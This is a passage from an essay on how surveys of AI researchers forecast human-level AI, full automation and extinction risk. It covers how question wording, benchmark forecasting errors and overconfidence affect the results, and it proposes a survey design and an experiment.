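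The groups agreed about truck drivers and nearly agreed about salespeople. Their estimates for surgeons were about 20 years apart, and for AI researchers, one group gave a 50% chance by the date to which the other gave 10%. Five milestones are too few to be more than suggestive, but the wording seems to matter more the further away people think a milestone is. Perhaps people already have a rough forecast for trucks but have to make one up on the spot for the automation of AI research, so their starting point may depend on the question. Someone asked for a date may be reluctant to write "300 years", while someone asked for a probability may start near zero because the event sounds strange.

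The effect was still there in 2023, when forecasts put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away under one wording and 34 years away under the other. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The movement may still reflect a real change in opinion because, as Grace and colleagues point out, even the later of the two 2023 answers was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. A survey that keeps its wording the same can therefore show that opinion has shifted, even if it is a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive.

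### Tasks or occupations

Changing what the question is about has a larger effect. AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI, which it defines by tasks, and others about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. But in 2016 the median estimate was 90 years away for full automation and 40 for HLMI. (The survey's own paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives 100 years for full automation.) Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

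The gap has appeared in every round. Portfolio reports the latest figures, from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 and 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 and 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 and 74 |

Full automation was about four times as far away as HLMI in each survey, so the two forecasts came no closer to agreement in proportion to the wait, even though the gap between them fell from 104 years to 56.

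Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest round don't either. The questions differ in several ways. Only the HLMI version tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations version comes after questions about four specific jobs, and thinking through a surgeon's work may make automation seem harder. Respondents may also imagine physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". Or they may be predicting when employers will adopt the machines, although the question tells them not to.

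In 2016, before respondents gave a date for full automation, they named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could take over, and gave a date for that. The median date for that job was 100 years away, ten years later than the median for all occupations. The two medians can't both be right, because machines can't do every job before they can do the last one. If everyone had answered both questions consistently, the median for all occupations would have been at least as late as the median for the named job. Either some respondents contradicted themselves or different people skipped the two questions.

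AI Impacts tried a third approach, which it credits to the economist Robin Hanson. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If a researcher says the area covered a fifth of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 40 years at the same pace. Hanson had found that this method gives much later dates than asking directly. But it assumes a steady pace, and 65% of the 2016 respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, while 11% said the first half. If the pace doubled from now on, the 40 years in the example would become 20.

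The published dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each person gives three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI Impacts fits a curve through each person's points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. For instance, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 40% and 35%, the average is 55%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% before 2045. But two of the three don't reach 50% until after 2045, so taking the median of the researchers' own 50% dates would give a later year from the same answers.

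### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts' risk figures look steadier. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5% again in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). It also mentions another study that found 2%. In 2023, AI Impacts asked four versions of the question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Its *FAQ* on its methods describes the result as robust.

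In December 2024, the median answer to the general question, about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In December 2024, 51% did across three versions combined, about the same as the highest 2023 figure.

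The "extremely bad" version asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which could push answers up. Someone with no firm opinion might start with 20% for each and adjust from there, leaving too much on extinction if it is very unlikely. However, the versions that ask about extinction directly gave medians at least as high, so this format can't be the main reason for the 5%.

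This evidence covers only small changes to questions answered in percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a bigger change when it asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute showed people the odds of some rare events and had them answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

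Tiny probabilities are awkward to express as percentages, so people who think an event is almost impossible may settle for 1%. But the examples of rare events shown with the odds format may have led people to give tiny numbers. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. We also don't know how AI researchers would respond, since the respondents were members of the public. Researchers who have already thought about the risk might change their answers much less. Still, we can't infer from similar answers to several percentage questions that researchers would give similar answers in odds.

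Researchers also disagree widely when the question is worded the same way. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024, a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. At least a quarter of them are therefore off by 12 percentage points or more, whatever probability the evidence supports.

### Why wording effects don't reveal the right answer

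Let $t$ be the chance of HLMI within 40 years that the available evidence supports. If one group says $a$ and a similar group says $b$, then

$$|a-t| + |b-t| \geq |a-b|$$

The 2016 respondents gave 50% under one wording and 30% under the other, so at least one group was off by ten points or more, but we can't tell from these answers which one. The right figure might be 45%, which would favour the first wording, or 25%, which would favour the second. It might also be 80% or 2%, in which case both groups were badly wrong.

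Grace and colleagues respond by giving the two wordings equal weight. This is sensible, because the midpoint's error is never larger than the average error of the two answers. A midpoint of 40% would be within ten points of the truth if the truth lay between the two answers. If it lay outside them, there would be no particular reason to expect the midpoint to be accurate.

Even if differently worded questions produced the same estimate, it could be wrong, since every wording could draw out the same mistake. A larger group of respondents could also share a mistake if they all learned from the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their typical estimate matches the median researcher's in December 2024, and having the models reason for longer barely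 changed it. But language models learn from human writing, which includes discussions of surveys of AI researchers, so their agreement with researchers is weak evidence that the figure is right.

A wording effect also doesn't prove that a question is difficult, meaning that the group as a whole forecasts it badly. Two wordings might push people equally far to either side of the right answer, which would make the combined forecast very accurate. To find out how well people forecast AI, we need questions with known outcomes.

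### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants predicted results on four benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On average, specialists gave the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and superforecasters gave them about 10%. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Specialists gave this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, though the two groups did about equally well across all the tournament's resolved questions.

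The institute's later panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the forecasts will be judged against the best score.

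In another round, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures these tasks by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

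| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

A record can't fall unless METR revises its measurements, so at least half of the public had already guessed too low. That wasn't true of the experts or superforecasters. But for the experts' median to be right, the record could rise by only about a tenth in the remaining seven and a half months, though it had doubled in less than three weeks.

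The experts' two forecasts also imply an oddly sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, while going from there to 8 hours in 2030 means doubling less than once every two years. The experts may have expected this slowdown, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions. These are medians, so perhaps no individual expert gave both forecasts.

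Judging by later surveys, researchers' forecasts haven't always been too late. When AI Impacts repeated 32 questions about particular tasks in 2023, the expected date had moved earlier for 21 of them since the previous year and later for the other 11, and the average change was only one year. For full automation, the 2023 respondents gave an earlier date than the 2016 respondents for a 50% chance, but a later date for a 10% chance.

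A change in forecasts doesn't prove that the earlier ones were wrong. The combined HLMI date has moved earlier each time, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and 2042, and a forecaster who knew she would keep moving her date earlier should have moved it already. But there have been only three changes, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The surveys also reached different people, and those who answered in 2023 may have overreacted to the recent launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

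LEAP avoids the problem of changing respondents by following the same people. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice estimated how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, like agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the averages rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Fifteen per cent of the participants raised their estimates by more than a point, while 11% lowered them by more than a point.

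Some older forecasts are due but hard to score. In 2016, both groups of AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than a human by 2026. Counting driverless trucks on the road wouldn't settle whether machines can do this, because the forecast was about feasibility, not adoption.

### Too low, or too sure?

The benchmark forecasts were mostly too low. Calling the forecasters overconfident would confuse expecting too little progress with overprecision, which is being too sure of one's forecast. The two mistakes need different corrections. In the example below, two forecasters predict scores on five benchmarks, and each is 90% sure that every score will fall between 20 and 40.

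| | Actual scores | Scores inside the range | Best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 38, 45, 47, 49, 52 | 1 of 5 | Move the ranges up |
| Ben | 8, 13, 30, 47, 52 | 1 of 5 | Widen the ranges |

Their ranges are equally unreliable. Anna could fix most of her errors by raising each range by about 15 points without widening it. The same shift would give Ben only one more correct range, because his ranges were too high on two benchmarks and too low on two others. We couldn't tell Anna from Ben if we knew only that one range in five contained the true score.

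Real forecasters on AI benchmarks look more like Anna, but we should be careful about how much we infer from the number of misses, because the benchmarks aren't independent. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave the outcomes of the four benchmark questions about a 10% chance on average. Four independent events with that chance would all happen only once in 10,000 tries. But a better way of training language models can raise scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge together. If the forecasters missed one such advance, they would miss on all four questions, and the four misses would amount to little more than one surprise. Forecasters who gave that advance a 10% chance might even have been reasonable.

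For the same reason, it would be premature to label everyone overprecise. Showing overprecision requires many forecasts whose errors don't all come from the same source, such as forecasts made in different years or on subjects where progress doesn't depend on the same models. The LiveCodeBench forecast helps a little, because the panel made it years after the tournament and again underestimated progress. By then, participants had seen language models improve quickly and could have allowed for it.

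### Are HLMI and extinction harder to predict than benchmarks?

Both groups did badly on the tournament's benchmark questions, and questions about HLMI might be harder still. Forecasters can extrapolate from a benchmark's past scores, usually only a year or two ahead, and there is an agreed way to measure the result. HLMI has no past cases, people will argue about whether it has arrived, and forecasting it means imagining decades of research.

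On the other hand, luck affects short-term forecasts more. One model doubled METR's record within weeks, and even a forecaster who had predicted the long-run trend perfectly could have missed that. Scores on a benchmark can also rise quickly because a developer decided to target it. Over 20 years, such bursts and lulls may partly cancel out, which could make HLMI easier to forecast in this one respect, though a small error about the speed of progress would also have longer to grow.

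Even if forecasters make the same kind of mistake about HLMI, we don't know how to correct it. In the latest survey, they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 18 years. If a milestone they expected in five years arrives after one, a reader could subtract the same four years from the HLMI forecast and get 2038, or cut the wait to a fifth and get 2028. She could also leave the date alone, reasoning that doing well on tests is only part of doing every job, and that forecasters may have been right about how long the rest will take. The benchmark record gives her some reason to suspect that the HLMI date is too late, but not enough to estimate by how much.

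The hard-easy effect doesn't help with the direction either, since it is a reason to move low forecasts up and high ones down.

The evidence bears less directly on extinction. A forecaster has to judge how capable AI will become, whether it will then be dangerous, and whether people will prevent extinction. Benchmarks are evidence mainly about the first. A forecaster who underestimated progress might raise her estimate of the risk because people would have less time to prepare. But if she already expected very capable AI eventually, and thought the risk was low because people could control it, a surprising score in mathematics would give her little reason to change her estimate.

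Waiting wouldn't provide much evidence about the extinction forecasts either. If humanity survives to 2100, that would favour a 1% forecast of extinction by then over a 25% forecast by odds of only 99 to 75, because both forecasts made survival the more likely outcome. The 1% forecast would still have the better Brier score, at 0.0001 against 0.0625.

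## How should a survey ask when nobody knows how hard the questions are?

Surveyors won't be able to score forecasts of HLMI or extinction for decades, so they don't know how hard those questions are. They can still work out which errors to expect at each level of difficulty and choose questions that will be useful at every level. Most of this is inference from quizzes, gambles and geopolitical forecasts, because none of the AI surveys described so far asked researchers to rank their own accuracy.

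### Harder than expected, easier, or neither

Suppose Marta and the other respondents each expect seven of their ten forecasts to be right. In Moore and Healy's model, their errors depend on how the true average compares with seven. The table shows the errors to expect on average.

| The questions are | Average number right | Error about one's own accuracy | Skill placement, with some idea how one did | Skill placement, with no idea |
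|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than expected | 5 | Overestimation | Underplacement | No error |
| Easier than expected | 9 | Underestimation | Overplacement | No error |
| As hard as expected | 7 | No error | No error | No error |

A question can be very hard without causing either error. If respondents expect to get five of ten two-choice questions right and do get five, they have judged themselves correctly, even though they did no better than chance. The benchmark forecasts suggest that AI questions are harder than forecasters expect, but a researcher who thinks forecasting HLMI is hopeless might do better than she expects.

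The table is about accuracy, not dates. If Marta overestimates how accurate she is, HLMI could still arrive either before or after 2045.

### What a middling or low rank means

Marta will get no feedback on her HLMI forecast for decades, so the last column applies to it however hard the question turns out to be. She has no evidence that she is better or worse than her peers, so she will probably put herself near the middle. Moore and Healy's participants did this before they saw each quiz. On average, they expected the other person to score the same as they would, because they had no reason to expect a difference, not because they were modest.

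A surveyor who asks respondents for their chance of finishing in each quarter of the group can distinguish those who don't know where they stand from those who have good reason to think they are average. Someone with no evidence should say 25% for each quarter. Someone with good reason to think she is average might say 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Both would name the 50th percentile if the surveyor asked for a single number.

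A low self-ranking doesn't show that someone's probabilities are cautious. Suppose two researchers both put themselves at the 30th percentile. One gives each of ten events a 55% chance, the other gives each a 95% chance, and six of the events happen. The first researcher's probabilities were five points too low and the second's were 35 points too high, even though they ranked themselves the same. A whole group can also rank itself too low and still be too sure of its answers, as people were after hard quizzes. So if AI researchers rank themselves low, that doesn't show that they have left enough room for error in their forecasts.

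### Comparing oneself with whom?

The original questionnaire referred to Marta's "colleagues" without identifying them. The surveyor should name a group whose answers she will have, such as "the people who complete this survey" rather than "AI researchers".

Even when a survey describes the group exactly, respondents have to guess who will take part. One of Caviola and Saad's participants expected social scientists in general to be too sceptical about digital minds, but expected the less sceptical ones to be more likely to take the survey. Caviola and Saad didn't test whether describing the group differently would have improved predictions.

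The surveyor should also ask about a randomly chosen respondent instead of the median one. Moore and Healy asked this way because a median varies much less than an individual's score, so people's beliefs about it reveal little about how much they think individuals differ. If Marta gives a range of dates that she is 80% sure contains a random respondent's 50% date for HLMI, the surveyor can compare her range with the actual spread of answers. This would test AI Impacts' 2016 guess that researchers didn't realise how widely their forecasts varied.

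The survey should ask Marta for her own answer and her prediction for the other respondent separately, in the same units, and the surveyor should subtract one from the other. People usually misplace themselves more when they make the comparison directly, though Moore and Healy note that this extra error may disappear when both versions of the question use the same format. This evidence comes mostly from students and members of the public, not from expert elicitation.

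Asking separately also keeps beliefs about AI apart from beliefs about other experts. In its 2025 question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, LEAP asked only what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers who run the panel, defended asking about peers with the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say progress is rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that Bob's answer is still useful if he has to predict what the panel will say.

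The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, replies that one question can't separate Bob's view from everybody else's. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is an even bet and that the panel will recognise it. Or she may think the panel will answer at random, whatever AI can do by then. titotal suggests asking for three things:

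- the probability of each scenario
- the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common answer
- the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid

The probability an expert gives each scenario shows what they believe about AI, and the surveyor can score their answers about the panel. This is an argument for a better questionnaire rather than a test of one. But titotal also reports that a superforecaster admitted misreading the original question, which was three and a half pages long, so the original could have been improved.

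### How well will everyone do?

A surveyor can ask respondents how many of the ten forecasts the average respondent will get right. The answers will measure how hard the questions seem to respondents, which may differ from how hard they are. The baseball fans in Li and colleagues' study, for instance, greatly overestimated how many weights other people would guess correctly. None of the expert surveys described so far tested whether such a question is useful.

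A version for HLMI would ask how many years the group's median date will miss by. The answers could reveal contradictions as soon as the survey closes. Suppose Marta expects the median date to be 2050 and is 80% sure that HLMI will arrive between 2040 and 2050. She should then be at least 80% sure that the median will miss by no more than ten years. If she says it will probably miss by more than thirty, at least one of her answers must be wrong. The surveyor could show her the conflict and let her decide what to change.

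### Questions that resolve within months

Respondents can't learn how they compare with others until some outcomes are known, so the questionnaire should include questions that resolve within a few months. The surveyor should then send each person her own score and the group's average. Her own score alone could make her estimate of where she stands less accurate, since she wouldn't know whether it reflected her skill or the difficulty of the questions.

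It would also help to include the score from predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat either this rule or one that extended the current trend on the resolved questions from its 2022 tournament. A respondent who learns only that she beat most of her peers may not realise that she and her peers all did worse than a simple rule.

The evidence on whether feedback improves self-placement is discouraging. Moore and Healy's participants kept misplacing themselves through 18 quizzes, even though they learned their percentile rank and one other person's score after each one. But each new quiz could be easy or hard, so they could learn little about the next quiz from their results on the previous one. Feedback should help more if the surveyor uses questions of similar difficulty every time, though none of the studies described so far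 tested this on AI researchers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, most of which language models drafted under human supervision, suggests supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. It also warns that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. A surveyor who wants to ask similar questions every year therefore shouldn't rely on benchmarks alone, and could add questions about prices, investment or electricity use.

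Short-term scores won't show whose HLMI forecast to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Errors on one subject also may not carry over to another. The participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the institute hopes to learn how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy five to eight years ahead.

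### Keeping the forecast itself

Even if respondents know their rank well, the surveyor still needs their probabilities. If every researcher halved their probability of human extinction, the ranking of their opinions would stay the same, but a government planning for the risk would have a very different forecast.

If the surveyor adjusts the forecasts, she should publish the originals too. An example from outside AI is *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It lists experts' median forecasts for six events, both with and without an adjustment for the experts' pessimism. A survey about HLMI, however, has no resolved HLMI forecasts from which to calculate such an adjustment.

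The best evidence from expert elicitation is about how to ask for absolute estimates. Welsh and Begg had 158 oil-industry staff forecast things such as commodity prices, share prices and the weather, 7 and 28 days ahead. For some questions, each person stated a minimum and a maximum. For others, they used the researchers' computer tool, repeatedly choosing which of two values they thought was closer to the truth. Both methods were supposed to give ranges that were certain to contain the outcome. The stated ranges missed it about 25% of the time, compared with about 7% for the ranges from the tool.

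The surveyor has to choose the range of values from which the tool starts, and a bad choice can spoil the results. Welsh and Begg set the range for the silver price too narrowly for their American participants, so some of them could not capture the true price. With HLMI, the surveyor would have to allow for dates centuries away and for the possibility that it never arrives. The tool also combines several techniques, and the experiments don't show which ones help.

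### Length, anchors and missing respondents

These additions take time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that experts already spend a median of 44 minutes on each LEAP survey. In an experiment by Welsh and Begg, people took 39 seconds per question to state a range and a best guess, and 90 seconds with the tool. At those rates, ten forecasts would take six and a half minutes without the tool and fifteen with it. A surveyor could save time by using the tool only for HLMI and asking for peer predictions on only two or three questions.

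Thinking about peers may also change people's own forecasts. Welsh and Begg reviewed earlier research and concluded that almost any number people have just seen can pull their estimates towards it. This bias, known as anchoring, affects experts as well as novices, and warning people about it doesn't help. If Marta has just predicted that her peers will say 2050, she may move her own date towards 2050.

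Some experts already use other people's forecasts in this way. One of Caviola and Saad's participants cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey as an influence on their answer about digital minds. Another started from a published figure for 2030, treating it as the lowest reasonable estimate. If many respondents do this, each new survey will partly repeat the last one, and agreement between surveys will be weaker evidence than it looks.

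The surveyor should therefore ask for people's own forecasts first and show them the group's results only afterwards. She could reverse the order of the two questions for a random tenth of respondents to see how much the order matters. None of the studies described so far measured how much peer predictions change people's own forecasts.

The figures a survey provides for guidance can also be wrong. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, it told respondents that the current share was 2%. Murphy and colleagues later put it at 4.1%, because the estimate in the paper they had relied on was revised. The median expert forecast was 18%, nine times the figure the experts saw but only about four times the revised one. We don't know what they would have forecast if they had seen 4.1%.

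Finally, a longer questionnaire may change who answers. Busy researchers might give up, while the promise of a score might attract people who enjoy forecasting. Moore and Healy worried that advertising their study as "Tons o' Trivia" would attract trivia enthusiasts who might overplace themselves, but they found no general overplacement. A surveyor could check for this by sending a random group of researchers a one-minute version with only the HLMI question. If their answers differ from answers to the full survey, the extra questions may have driven some people away or influenced those who stayed.

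### An experiment on three-month forecasts

Surveyors could test the main recommendations on questions that resolve within three months. A test with 1,200 AI researchers would require about 12,000 invitations if 10% accepted.

The organisers run a pilot to find out which types of question are easy and which are hard. A question might ask whether the top score on a benchmark will rise by five points, or whether a company will release a model by a certain date. They then write new questions of the types that pilot forecasters got about 90% right and the types they got about 55% right. Because the organisers label the new questions easy or hard before the outcomes are known, they can't create a hard-easy effect by sorting them afterwards.

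They then make six easy sets and six hard sets of ten questions each. Using several sets matters because one unexpected release could make everyone wrong about the same question. Each researcher forecasts one easy set and one hard set without knowing which is which. After each set, she compares herself with a randomly chosen participant who had the same questions. The organisers randomly assign her to one of three ways of doing so:

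| Group | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in words | How will your forecasts compare with the other person's? | Seven options, from "much worse" to "much better" |
| Direct, in numbers | The same | Seven options, from "at least 3 fewer right" to "at least 3 more right" |
| Indirect | How many will you get right, and how many will the other person get right? | Two numbers from 0 to 10, which the organisers subtract |

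The two direct groups estimate afterwards how many questions they got right, so the organisers can measure overestimation in all three groups. The organisers also show a random half of each group the pilot results for each set of questions, for example "earlier forecasters got 5.5 out of 10 right on questions like these". This makes six groups of 200 people each.

Three months later, the researchers learn how many forecasts they got right in each set, but not how others did. They answer the comparison question again and then receive the full results.

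The main measure is the difficulty gap, or how much better people think they compare with others on the easy set than on the hard one. To put all three groups on the same seven-point scale, the organisers count any difference larger than three as three. The leading accounts of the reversal predict different gaps:

| Account | Direct or indirect, both in numbers | Words or numbers | With the pilot results |
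|---|---|---|---|
| People know too little about others (Moore and Healy) | Same gap | Same gap | The gap nearly disappears |
| People think mainly about themselves (egocentric weighting) | Larger gap when direct | Little difference | The gap remains in direct comparisons |
| People confuse doing well with doing better (conflation) | Little or no gap in either | Larger gap in words | The gap remains in words |
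| People reason well from coarse evidence (Benoît and Dubra) | Same gap | Same gap, if everyone reads the words alike | The average gap disappears, but most people may still expect a small lead on easy sets and a small deficit on hard ones |

More than one explanation could be right. If the pilot results halve the gap in every group, and the remaining gap is largest among people who answered in words, then both missing information and conflation contribute to it.

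If Moore and Healy's account is right, the gap should be small before the outcomes are known, because researchers will have little idea how they did. Researchers should still overestimate their accuracy on the hard set and underestimate it on the easy one, unless they have seen the pilot results. The gap should grow once they learn their own scores. Egocentric weighting and conflation also predict this growth, because both depend on people knowing how well they did, so growth alone wouldn't show which explanation is right.

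Even 1,200 researchers might be too few to detect conflation. If the difficulty gap varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, comparing the 400 people who answered in words with the 400 who made direct comparisons in numbers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.36 points. In Moore's cleanest experiment, the wording made a difference of only about 0.25 points. Having the same chance of detecting that would take about 800 people in each group.

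At the end, the organisers could ask each researcher how the accuracy of her HLMI forecast will compare with the other person's. If people place themselves near the middle when they lack evidence, the answers should average close to zero. But researchers who have just received low scores may also rank their HLMI forecasts low. They would be assuming that skill at forecasting the next three months carries over to the next few decades, and nobody can yet show that it does.
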